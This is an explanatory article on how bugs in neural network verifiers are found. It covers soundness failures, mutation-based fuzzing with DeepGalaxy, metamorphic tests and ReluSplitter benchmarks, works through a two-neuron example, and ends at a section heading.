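# Testing neural network verifiers: how bugs in formal verification tools for deep networks are found

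## What a neural network verifier promises and how its answer can be wrong

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network meets a specification, which states a condition on the inputs and a condition the outputs must meet whenever the inputs satisfy the first. The proof would cover every input in a region, usually infinitely many, whereas running the network on a million test images shows only how it behaves on those images. This broader coverage interests people who want to use networks in aircraft or medical devices. Much of this interest dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small to see could make very accurate classifiers change their answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen verifiers in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Since 2020,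 verifier developers have competed annually in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

Verifiers are complicated programs, written for speed, and they contain bugs. Some of those bugs make verifiers report that they have proved something false.

### Networks and specifications

Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The usual choice in verification is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. For any given pattern of which neurons are on and which are off, it reduces to a single linear formula, but n neurons have up to 2^n such patterns.

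Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, an early attempt to test verifiers automatically, write a specification in this form:

For all x: if pre(x) and y = N(x), then post(x, y).

Here N is the network, x its input and y its output. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an example from a real controller. Its networks take five measurements of the positions and motion of two aircraft and choose one of five pieces of advice. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

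The standard case is local robustness, which requires the network to keep classifying an input x0 correctly when each coordinate changes by at most ε. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) expresses this through the margin between classes. If f_c is the score of the correct class, the margin f_c(x) − f_i(x) must be greater than 0 for every other class i and every x in this region around x0.

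A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), with the property y > 0 for all x within 0.5 of 1.

Between 0.5 and 1, the second neuron is off and y = x. Between 1 and 1.5, it is on and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The output therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 and falls back to 0.5, so its minimum is 0.5 and the property holds. If y is the margin between two classes, this property is local robustness with x0 = 1 and ε = 0.5.

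### How verifiers look for a proof

A verifier returns "holds" if it has found a proof, "violated" if it has found a counterexample (a concrete input inside the allowed region for which the network breaks the specification), and "unknown" if it has found neither. Most tools work by searching for a violation, so they often print "unsat" instead of "holds", meaning that no violation can exist, and "sat" instead of "violated". The user therefore has to give the tool the negation of the property. The file for the running example specifies an x between 0.5 and 1.5 with y ≤ 0, and the desired result is "unsat".

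Marabou is one of the verifiers that use constraint solving. It combines the network and the negated property into one system of constraints and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula containing arithmetic. In the running example, the first neuron is always on because x ≥ 0.5. If the second neuron is off, then y = x, and y ≤ 0 contradicts x ≥ 0.5. If it is on, then y = 2 − x, and y ≤ 0 requires x ≥ 2, which is outside the region. Neither case allows y ≤ 0, so no counterexample exists. The method is exact but can be very slow. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and in the worst case the number of on/off patterns to examine doubles with every neuron.

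ERAN and PyRAT use abstract interpretation, which pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. The true set of values soon becomes complicated, so at each layer the tool replaces it with a simpler shape guaranteed to contain it. The crudest shape is a box, which bounds each neuron's value with its own interval. PyRAT mostly uses zonotopes, symmetric many-sided solids that a linear layer maps to other zonotopes.

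Interval bounds, or boxes, are too loose to prove the property in the running example. If x is in [0.5, 1.5], then ReLU(x) is in [0.5, 1.5], x − 1 is in [−0.5, 0.5], and ReLU(x − 1) is in [0, 0.5]. Doubling the last interval and subtracting gives y between 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. Every step is correct, and the result contains the true range, 0.5 to 1. But the lower bound is negative, so a verifier that uses only intervals must return "unknown" even though the property holds. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. For y to reach −0.5, the first neuron would have to output 0.5, which happens only at x = 0.5, while the second also outputs 0.5, which happens only at x = 1.5.

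Better shapes keep some of the connection between neurons. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepPoly, a method behind ERAN, as its worked example. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a lower and an upper bound, each as a number and as a linear expression in terms of earlier neurons. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from l below zero to u above it, the upper expression is the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, this gives ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5x − 0.25. Substituting this back gives y ≥ x − 2(0.5x − 0.25) = 0.5. The x cancels and the bound is exact in this very small network, but in a deep one the bounds usually get looser from layer to layer.

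Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT deal with the slack by combining bound propagation, which computes linear bounds of this kind, with branch and bound. Where the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem and bounds each piece, repeating as needed. With two cuts, even plain intervals are enough for the running example. The first cut, at 1, gives y ≥ 0.5 on [0.5, 1] but only y ≥ 0 on [1, 1.5], which doesn't prove y > 0. Cutting the second piece at 1.25 gives lower bounds of 0.5 and 0.25. A tool can also split on whether a neuron is on or off. Alpha-beta-CROWN computes its bounds on graphics processors and tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent. NeuralSAT searches like a SAT solver and uses each contradiction it finds to prune later branches.

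The families overlap (PyRAT branches too). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this year's best performers were again bound-propagation tools with branch and bound. Many verifiers first run a quick adversarial attack, a gradient-guided search for a counterexample, and start the computationally demanding proof only if the attack finds none. In these verifiers, a test case with an easy counterexample never reaches the proof code.

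### Soundness, completeness and the ways to fail

A verifier is sound if the property is true whenever it reports "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case rather than answering "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as predicting every true property to be true, and notes that terminology varies across the literature. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, while exhaustive case splitting is in theory both sound and complete. Soundness covers only one of the three verdicts, "holds", so a program that always printed "unknown" or always printed "violated" would be sound.

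A false "holds" breaks soundness, and it is the dangerous failure because someone may rely on it to deploy the network. Zhou and colleagues traced one to auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of numbers with its mean, and the window's size and the step by which it moves are separate settings. The library's code treated the two as equal. When they differed, it produced unsound bounds without warning, and both verifiers reported proofs for regions in which the researchers had planted counterexamples. The developers have since fixed the bug. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, came across another bug, also since fixed, in how a popular verifier handled "or" in the output condition. A bug there is serious because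 robustness checks on classifiers with more than two classes need "or" to express a violation, in which any one of the wrong classes may win.

When a verifier wrongly answers "violated", the counterexample it returns is invalid. For the running example, it might return x = 2, where y is 0 but which lies outside the region, or x = 1.2, where y is 0.8. Anyone can detect the error by checking that the input is allowed and running the network on it. Agate, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, returned many invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output. Troxell and colleagues saw several verifiers report violations on networks that were provably robust by a very thin margin, mostly because of numerical tolerance, which has more to do with rounding than with faulty logic. A false alarm wastes time and can prevent a good network from being certified,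 but it doesn't lead anyone to trust a bad network.

Crashes are the easiest failures to notice. Xie and Zhang count both abnormal exits and wrong verdicts as bugs, which is reasonable, although a crashed verifier hasn't given a false verdict.

A parsing error is harder to spot, because the tool may then correctly solve the wrong problem. Verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the specification from a VNN-LIB file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the first version of VNN-LIB for having neither a formal syntax nor a formal semantics, which led solvers to implement mutually incompatible variants. ONNX is not much better specified. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence.

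A small parsing error can reverse a verifier's answer. If the region in the running example is widened to every x within 1 of 1, y falls to exactly 0 at x = 0 and x = 2, so a file asking for y ≤ 0 now has a solution. If a parser reads ≤ as <, the solution disappears and the answer changes from "violated" to "holds", even if every later step of the proof is correct. This example is invented, but strict inequality has caused trouble in practice. Agate's parser did not support it when its developer submitted the tool. The new version of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and semantics and comes with ready-made parsers. Every benchmark in that year's main track had a specification in the new format, though tools fell back on the old one when they met constructs they did not support. The new format still leaves a gap between the trained network and the file that is verified. The proof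 applies to the ONNX file, which is normally a converted copy of the trained network, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified.

"Unknown" and timeouts assert nothing about the network, so they don't count as wrong answers. The competition scores them accordingly, giving 0 points for a timeout, an "unknown" or a runtime error, 10 for a correct verdict and minus 150 for an incorrect one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports on general-purpose software verifiers run on 912 programs containing neural network code. One of them, 2LS, was of little use but never wrong, answering "unknown" 894 times. PeSCo gave 24 correct "safe" verdicts and 10 incorrect ones, which surely makes it the worse tool to rely on for a safety claim. However, a programming mistake that makes bounds needlessly loose will also show up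 as "unknown", and a tester who looks only for wrong verdicts will miss it.

### Flawed theory and flawed code

A false "holds" can come from an error in the mathematics or in the program. Suppose someone drops the constant term from the DeepPoly line and uses ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5(x − 1), which is false at both ends of the region. This gives y ≥ x − (x − 1) = 1, so a verifier using it would "prove" that y > 0.9, although y is 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the mistake is in the published method, every faithful implementation has it, whereas a programmer who leaves the term out of a correct method makes only that one program wrong. The verifier's output is the same in both cases.

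Developers normally guard against flawed theory with a pen-and-paper proof that each abstract transformer, the rule that carries a shape through one operation of the network, is sound. A transformer is sound if the output shape always contains every value the operation can produce from values in the input shape. Singh and colleagues built ProveSound, a tool that checks this automatically for networks of arbitrary architecture. They also explain that the original proof is often not enough, because implementers adjust the method to make it faster or more precise and unintentionally change the mathematics, so the proof no longer covers what the program does. ProveSound can check the adjusted rules once someone has written them in its specification language, but it does not check the C++ or Python code that actually runs. The pooling bug would have passed such a check because the theory of average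 pooling was correct.

Occasionally a verifier's underlying theory is known to be unsound. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the network's outputs, refines the extremes by optimisation and reports "unsat", meaning the property holds, if it finds no violation within the resulting range. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, so SobolBox can wrongly report that a property holds even when the tool is working as designed.

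### Why verifiers are hard to test

A tester of an ordinary program varies its input, such as a file or some values. A verifier's input is a network and a specification, so Xie and Zhang define a test case as a pair of the two. Changing either one can change the correct answer. In the running example, widening the region from 0.5 to 1 on each side makes the property fail for the same network. Raising the weight 2 to 3 while keeping the original region also makes it fail, because y becomes 0 at x = 1.5. The possible networks and specifications are practically endless, and a tester reaches a bug like the one in the pooling code only with the right kind of layer and the right settings.

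A more serious difficulty is that testers usually have no oracle, meaning a source of correct answers. A network with two neurons can be worked out by hand, but for one of realistic size, finding the right answer is the problem the verifier exists to solve. A "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample that testers can check, but a "holds" verdict ordinarily comes with nothing they can run. A failed search for counterexamples proves little when the region contains infinitely many points. Even the competition lacks an oracle, as Ladner and colleagues state that the true answer to a given instance is generally not known in advance.

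Zhou and colleagues report that the alpha-beta-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers built on the architecture of language models, to the 2023 contest. Marabou reported that it had verified every instance. No participant could find a counterexample to any of them, so no one could refute Marabou's result during the contest. It later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

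## Making new test cases by changing the network or the specification

Training a new network for every test would be slow, so testers usually make a small change, called a mutation, to an existing test case. The resulting test case is called a mutant. Xie and Zhang's tool, DeepGalaxy, starts from one robustness property with a radius of 0.1 and one network that reads handwritten MNIST digits and has three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It then changes either the network's weights or the numbers in the specification. A mutated network may read digits badly, but it can still be used to test a verifier, which should give correct answers about bad networks too.

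### Changing the weights

The five network mutations in DeepGalaxy come from *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which used them instead to measure how good a set of test images was. *DeepMutation* made many slightly damaged copies of a trained network and checked how often the images exposed the damage. For each copy, it calculated the fraction of classes in which the copy misclassified at least one image that the original network got right, then averaged these fractions over all copies. It discarded copies with a very high error rate because they behaved too differently from the original.

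Fuyuan Zhang co-wrote both papers, but they use mutants differently. Ma and colleagues used them to test images, whereas Xie and Zhang give them to verifiers as inputs, so Xie and Zhang don't need to discard a badly damaged network.

The running example is the network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), with the property that y > 0 for x within 0.5 of 1. It is small enough that a reader can follow each mutation by hand. Its output neuron multiplies the values of the two hidden neurons by 1 and −2.

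Gaussian fuzzing adds random noise to weights, which Xie and Zhang draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If the noise is added only to the −2 in the running example, the property still holds unless the weight falls to −3 or below. This requires noise at least two standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 2%. In a real network, the same noise is much larger relative to the weights. A standard way of initialising a ReLU neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, gives its weights a standard deviation of about 0.05, a tenth of the noise's. Xie and Zhang do not specify how many weights they change at once. The software from the 2018 project mutates 1% of the neurons by default, according to *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026).

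Weight shuffling rearranges the weights on a chosen neuron's incoming connections. Each hidden neuron in the running example has only one incoming weight, so shuffling changes nothing and the test is wasted. Shuffling the output neuron's two weights gives y = −2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), which is negative throughout the region.

Neuron effect blocking sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so the next layer receives nothing from it. Blocking the second hidden neuron leaves y = ReLU(x), which is at least 0.5, and the property still holds. Blocking the first leaves y = −2 ReLU(x − 1), which is never positive.

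Neuron activation inverse flips the sign of the sum that a neuron passes to its activation function, which is the same as multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and its constant by −1. Applied to the second hidden neuron, it gives y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0.5, y = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the property is now false.

The correct answer depends on where the sign is flipped. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same mutation as inverting the sign of the neuron's activation value. If that means the value after the ReLU, the mutated network computes y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1), which never drops below 0.5, so the property holds. Two tools could therefore apply a mutation of the same name to the same neuron and get test cases with opposite correct answers. A bug report needs to include the mutated network, since the name of the mutation is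 not enough to rebuild it.

Neuron switch swaps two neurons in a layer but leaves the outgoing weights in place, so each neuron gets the other's. In the running example, this gives y = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x). Shuffling the output neuron's weights gave the same function, so a tool that picks mutations at random can run the same test twice.

All five mutations change only numbers in the network and keep its layers, their order and their settings the same. DeepGalaxy's starting network has no pooling layer, so it could not have found the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, however many rounds it ran. Ma and colleagues' software can also remove a layer, but *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* leaves this mutation out because earlier studies suggested it tends to produce trivial mutants, which almost any test image exposes. That is a good reason to leave it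 out when testing the images, but not when testing verifiers, because an unusual arrangement of layers may run verifier code that no other test has run.

### Changing the specification

DeepGalaxy has four mutations for specifications, which Xie and Zhang designed themselves. These mutations change the property being checked but not the network. Constant addition adds a random value to a number in the specification, constant subtraction subtracts a random value from a number, constant removal deletes a number, and constant switch exchanges two numbers. In Xie and Zhang's example, constant addition raises the robustness radius from 0.1 to 0.15.

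The running example has a centre of 1 and a radius of 0.5, and each mutation can be worked out exactly:

| Mutation | New region | Is y > 0 throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.7 to the radius | x within 1.2 of 1 | No, y = −0.2 at x = 2.2 |
| Subtract 0.2 from the radius | x within 0.3 of 1 | Yes, y is at least 0.7 |
| Subtract 0.7 from the radius | x within −0.2 of 1 | Yes, because no such x exists |
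| Remove the upper limit on x | x at least 0.5 | No, y = −8 at x = 10 |
| Switch centre and radius | x within 1 of 0.5 | No, y = 0 at x = 0 |

Removal is the vaguest of the four, since Xie and Zhang do not explain what remains after a constant is removed. The table covers the case where the whole limit disappears. If the constant became zero instead, removing the radius would leave the single point x = 1, where the property holds. Bound propagation also has to start from a finite range for every input, so a test with a missing limit probably checks how a tool handles odd files more than it checks the tool's proofs.

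The effect of a mutation also depends on how the specification is written. Local robustness is defined with a single radius, but a VNN-LIB file usually gives a lower and an upper limit for every input, or 1,568 numbers for an MNIST image. Adding 0.05 to the radius widens every pixel's range in both directions, while adding 0.05 to one number in the file moves only one end of one pixel's range and will rarely change the correct answer. The smaller change is still a useful test of code that treats inputs separately, because ordinary robustness benchmarks give nearly every pixel a range of the same width.

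Subtraction can make the radius negative, which leaves the region empty. For example, no x lies within −0.2 of 1. The property is then vacuously true, because only an x in the region could violate it. The correct verdict is "holds", though the user learns nothing about the network from it.

Swapping constants in a file causes the same problem. The file for the running example has three constants, the limits 0.5 and 1.5 on x and the threshold 0 on y. If the two limits are swapped, x must be at least 1.5 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. If the upper limit is swapped with the threshold, x must be at least 0.5 and at most 0, which is also impossible. Only swapping the lower limit with the threshold leaves a non-empty region.

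Verifiers may reasonably treat an empty region in different ways. One may print "unsat", another may reject the file, and a third may crash. DeepGalaxy reports a possible bug whenever verifiers disagree, so it would flag this case even if none of them had made a mistake in a proof. Some code may not detect the empty region at all. Given a lower limit of 1.2 and an upper limit of 0.8, plain interval arithmetic returns a lower bound of 1.2 and an upper bound of 0.4 for y. The tool then reports "holds" because 1.2 is greater than 0, and this answer is correct only by accident.

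A tester can screen out most of these mutants by checking whether any lower limit exceeds its upper limit. If constraints in the specification link several inputs, the check needs a linear-programming solver, which still takes far less computation than verification. A few empty regions are worth keeping to test how a verifier checks its input, as long as the tester doesn't count the results as soundness bugs.

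### Mutants that test little

A verifier can wrongly report "holds" only when the property is false, so a tester looking for unsound proofs needs mutants that violate the property. But many verifiers run an adversarial attack first, and if the property fails nearly everywhere, the attack succeeds at once and the proof code never runs. Shuffling the output weights of the running example produces such a mutant, because every x in the region is a counterexample.

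Specification mutations give the tester more control. With a radius of 1.2, the property fails on a sixth of the region. With a radius of 1.01, it fails only where x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 2, about 1% of the region, so a hundred random samples would miss every counterexample more than a third of the time. A gradient-guided attack would still find one easily in such a small network. In a network with hundreds of inputs, counterexamples are much harder to find when the radius is just past the point of failure. But nobody knows in advance where that point is, and a tester can only approach it by trying different radii.

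Network mutations can also make a property trivially false by changing the class the network gives the central image. Xie and Zhang's robustness property requires every nearby image to get the same class as the central image, whatever that class is, but a specification file has to name the class. Suppose the file requires the class "7" and the mutated network classifies the central image as a 1. The central image is then a counterexample, and a verifier can find it by running the network once. To avoid this, the tester has to run each mutated network on the central image and write the resulting class into the file.

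At the other extreme, a mutation may not change the function. Mutation testers call the result an equivalent mutant and regard it as waste, because it gives the same output as the original on every test image. *MuFF* (2025) explains that DeepMutation++, a later version of the 2018 software, discards trivial mutants using an accuracy threshold that users find hard to set. The wrong value can leave them with no mutants or only equivalent ones.

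### Changes with a known effect

An equivalent mutant can be very useful if the tester knows that it is equivalent. The verifier should give the same answer for the mutant as for the original, so if one answer is "holds" and the other is "violated", one of them is wrong. The tester needs neither an oracle nor a second verifier to detect this. This is an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes a program's input in a way whose effect on the correct output is known, then checks that the program's outputs are consistent with that effect.

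Several changes to a specification have effects that follow from logic alone:

- Shrinking the region cannot turn "holds" into "violated", because every input in the smaller region was already in the larger one. By the same reasoning, enlarging it cannot turn "violated" into "holds".
- Relaxing the output condition, for instance from y > 0 to y > −0.1, cannot turn "holds" into "violated".
- If a tester cuts the region into pieces, the property holds on the whole exactly when it holds on every piece.

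If a verifier proves a property on a large region but times out on a smaller one, the two results are consistent, though the verifier may have a performance problem.

The invented verifier that uses ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5(x − 1), the DeepPoly line without its constant, shows how such a test can work. If it runs no attack beforehand, it wrongly reports that y > 0.9 throughout the original region. The tester then shrinks the region to run from 0.5 to 0.9. There x − 1 is always negative, so the second neuron is always off and the verifier no longer needs the faulty line. It correctly works out that y = x and reports a violation at x = 0.5. This contradicts the first verdict, which must be wrong because x = 0.5 also lies in the original region.

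Whether the test catches the bug depends on the region the tester chooses. If the tester shrinks it to the range from 0.6 to 1.4, the second neuron can still be on or off, so the verifier uses the faulty line again and gives the same wrong answer. The main weakness of metamorphic testing is that it catches a bug only if the bug affects the two runs differently. Changes that make the verifier run different code are therefore more useful.

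Other changes preserve the network's function exactly. For example, two neurons in the same layer can be exchanged together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. In the running example, this turns ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) into −2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x), which is the same sum in a different order. DeepGalaxy's neuron switch is the same except that it leaves the outgoing weights in place. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also preserves the function. Doubling the numbers going into the second hidden neuron and halving its outgoing weight gives y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2), which equals the original function.

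These relations are stricter than the ones about regions, since neither "holds" nor "violated" may change. The mutant's equivalence to the original has to be shown algebraically, because a mutant that agrees with the original on ten thousand test images may still differ from it somewhere in the region, and one differing input can be enough to change the correct answer.

### ReluSplitter

Reordering or rescaling neurons leaves a network about as hard to verify as before. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) introduced ReluSplitter, a program that turns a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. Li and Nguyen built it mainly to measure performance. Many benchmarks had become too easy for modern verifiers, while others were still too hard. Retraining networks to get benchmarks of intermediate difficulty took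 a lot of computation and left the correct answers unknown.

ReluSplitter relies on the difference between stable and unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable over a region if it is always on or always off there, and the verifier can then replace it with a linear formula at no cost. If it can be either, it is unstable, and the verifier has to approximate it or consider the two cases separately. ReluSplitter makes stable neurons unstable in four steps:

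1. It computes a range from l to u for z, the sum that each neuron in a layer passes to its ReLU.
2. It selects neurons to split. By default it takes those that are always on, because they usually affect the property more than neurons that are always off.
3. For each selected neuron it chooses an offset τ between l and u, a positive factor p and a negative factor q.
4. It replaces the neuron with three new ones: a = ReLU(p(z − τ)), b = ReLU(q(z − τ)) and m = ReLU(a/p + b/q + τ).

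Because τ lies inside the range of z, z − τ can be positive or negative, which makes a and b unstable. When z is greater than τ, b is 0 and a/p is z − τ, so the sum inside m is z. When z is less than τ, a is 0 and b/q is z − τ, so the sum is again z. When z equals τ, a and b are both 0 and the sum is τ, which equals z. So m always outputs ReLU(z), as the original neuron did.

Neurons a and b replace the old neuron, and m goes in an extra layer after them. For each neuron that ReluSplitter doesn't split, it adds a forwarding neuron to the extra layer that copies the original neuron's output. Splitting ten neurons in one layer still adds only one layer. In a convolutional layer, where one filter is applied at many positions in the image, ReluSplitter splits the whole filter and looks for the offset that destabilises the most positions.

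In the running example, the first hidden neuron is always on, since its sum is x and x lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Taking τ = 1, p = 1 and q = −1 gives

a = ReLU(x − 1), b = ReLU(1 − x), m = ReLU(a − b + 1).

The network now has three unstable neurons instead of one, so there are eight possible on/off patterns instead of two. All three neurons switch at x = 1, so only two of these patterns occur elsewhere in the region, but the verifier has to determine that.

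Linear bounds also get worse. DeepPoly's upper line for b is 0.75 − 0.5x. Together with a ≥ 0, this gives m ≥ 0.25 + 0.5x. The second hidden neuron still has its old upper line, 0.5x − 0.25, and subtracting it twice leaves y ≥ 0.75 − 0.5x. This bound is 0 at x = 1.5, so it no longer proves y > 0. On the original network, which computes the same function, the same method proved y ≥ 0.5. A verifier can still prove y > 0 with extra work, either by splitting the region at x = 1 or by adjusting its lines. For example, replacing a ≥ 0 with the equally valid a ≥ 0.5(x − 1) gives y ≥ 0.25.

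The equivalence holds even if the ranges from the first step are wrong, because Li and Nguyen's proof covers any offset and any factors with the right signs. This matters because ReluSplitter computes the ranges with auto_LiRPA, the library that once had the pooling bug. A wrong range could only produce a split that fails to make the neuron unstable, which would make the test easier than intended but leave the correct answer unchanged. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so Li and Nguyen choose the factors at random from a moderate range to keep rounding errors small.

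### How much harder the rewritten networks are

Li and Nguyen ran alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and nnenum (another competition verifier) on test cases from past competitions. They kept 350 cases that the verifiers could solve quickly and allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions. They ran Marabou and nnenum only on the fully connected networks because both often time out on convolutional ones.

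A rewritten network is also larger, which might slow a verifier down by itself. To separate the two effects, Li and Nguyen built a control version of each network, with the same number of added neurons but with settings that create no new instability. They ran everything five times and used the median time. Their measure of slowdown is the new time divided by the old time, minus 1, so a slowdown of 1 means that verification took twice as long. These are the results for 41 test cases on fully connected MNIST networks:

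| Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, largest | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 | 3 |
| Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 | 1 |

The mean slowdowns are large mostly because of a few extreme cases. At least half of alpha-beta-CROWN's test cases took no more than about 10% longer. Li and Nguyen attribute this to fixed overhead, such as loading libraries and reading files, which makes up most of the running time on very easy cases. Timeouts, by contrast, lower the measured slowdown, since a run that hits the limit would have taken longer. Marabou's figures in particular are probably too low.

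The effect also varies between benchmarks. On the small ACAS Xu networks, alpha-beta-CROWN did not slow down on average. On the residual image networks, its mean slowdown was 6.23, but the control networks accounted for 3.05 of that, so nearly half came from size alone. The clearest evidence of real difficulty comes from a rerun of 55 rewritten convolutional and residual cases on which alpha-beta-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out. Li and Nguyen raised the time limit tenfold, to 20 minutes, and only 7 were solved.

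Across nearly 1,100 combinations of verifier and original test case in the experiment, no verifier answered "holds" for the original and "violated" for its rewritten or control version, or the reverse. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment used only cases that the verifiers could already solve easily. The networks also contained common types of layer, and many people have already exercised the code that handles them. The hardest rewrites provided no evidence about soundness, because the verifiers timed out on them and a timeout can't contradict another answer.

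nnenum did crash on some of the rewritten networks after solving both the original and the control versions, which suggests a bug in how it handles the new structure. There were oddities in running time as well. Marabou was faster on the control networks than on the smaller originals, and alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on some residual controls although it solved the corresponding originals and ReluSplitter versions without trouble. These are not wrong answers, but a developer would want to look into them.

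Troxell and colleagues correctly object that ReluSplitter takes its correct answers from the original benchmark and varies only one source of difficulty. If nobody knows whether the original property holds, rewriting the network doesn't reveal it, so ReluSplitter cannot by itself supply the correct answer. A metamorphic test doesn't need the correct answer, because the tester only checks that the verifier's answers for the original and rewritten networks agree. The lack of variety is a more serious problem for finding bugs, because every rewrite adds the same pattern of neurons and so tends to exercise the same parts of a verifier.

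Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark with both original and rewritten networks. The competition scores each test case separately, but anyone with the results can compare a verifier's answers on the two versions of a network.

### Checks below the level of the verdict

A verifier can reach the right verdict from wrong bounds, in which case comparing verdicts will not reveal the error. The verifier with the missing constant concludes that y ≥ 1 in the running example. If the property is y > 0, it reports "holds", which is correct.

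ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a check for errors of this kind. According to Ladner and colleagues, it runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with the bounds from its abstract execution, a method they credit to a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui. Every value in a real run must lie within the bounds computed for the region. A single run at any x in the region except 1 exposes the faulty line. At x = 0.5, for example, the second neuron outputs 0, but the line puts its output at −0.25 or less.

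This check also works when the property is true, which makes it more sensitive than comparing verdicts. It also identifies the neuron where the bounds first go wrong. However, it needs access to the verifier's internal bounds, whereas DeepGalaxy needs only the final answers. Sampling can also miss a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs.

Faults can also lie in the software a verifier runs on. Alpha-beta-CROWN, for instance, computes its bounds with PyTorch, a deep learning framework. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applied metamorphic testing to PyTorch, to the framework MindSpore, and to ONNX, starting from 17 well-known models. Its tool, ModelMeta, found 31 bugs, of which developers confirmed 27 and had fixed 11. Seven of the 31 wasted resources or slowed execution, which would not make a proof unsound. Wrong numerical results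 are more dangerous, because they could make a verifier compute a wrong bound even if its own code were correct.

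## Choosing the next test case and running the testing loop

One mutation rarely exposes a bug, so DeepGalaxy applies mutations in a loop and lets them accumulate. This is called fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly generates new inputs for the software under test and checks for failures. DeepGalaxy keeps its test cases in a pool and creates each new one by mutating an existing one. The rule for choosing which case to mutate determines how far the tests drift from the original network.

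### DeepGalaxy's loop

The tester supplies one network and one specification (together, the seed), the verifiers to test, a selection rule and a maximum number of rounds. The algorithm that Xie and Zhang published then works like this:

1. Put the seed in the pool.
2. Begin a round by picking one test case from the pool with the selection rule.
3. Apply a randomly chosen mutation operator to it, which gives one or more mutants.
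4. Run every verifier on the first mutant and collect the verdicts.
5. If any two verdicts differ, return a bug report and stop.
6. Otherwise discard the verdicts and repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next mutant.
7. Once all the mutants have passed, add them to the pool and start another round.

Two rounds on the running example show why the choice of test case matters. Suppose the loop tests a correct verifier and the invented one that leaves the constant out of its DeepPoly line, and neither runs an attack first. In round 1, the loop blocks the second hidden neuron, which leaves y = ReLU(x). Both verifiers correctly return "holds", and the loop adds the mutant to the pool. In round 2, Gaussian fuzzing happens to add −1.1 to the second hidden neuron's outgoing weight.

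If the loop picks the seed for round 2, that weight goes from −2 to −3.1. Then y is −0.05 at x = 1.5, so the property is false, but the faulty verifier still derives y ≥ 0.725 and returns "holds". The verdicts differ, so the loop reports a bug. If the loop picks the mutant from round 1 instead, the weight goes from 0 to −1.1, the property stays true, and both verifiers return "holds", so the loop misses the bug.

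Read literally, the algorithm runs the verifiers only on mutants, so it never tests the seed. It also counts "unknown" from one verifier and "holds" from another as different verdicts, which would happen often because ERAN is incomplete. The program that Xie and Zhang ran presumably treats "unknown" separately.

The algorithm as printed also stops at the first disagreement, so finding five bugs would take at least five runs. The testers must have restarted it or used a version that continues after a disagreement. Restarting works badly when one bug is common. If a tenth of all mutants trigger it, a run lasts ten rounds on average and has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting through 100 rounds. Restarted runs would keep finding the same bug until someone fixed it.

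### How deep each selection rule goes

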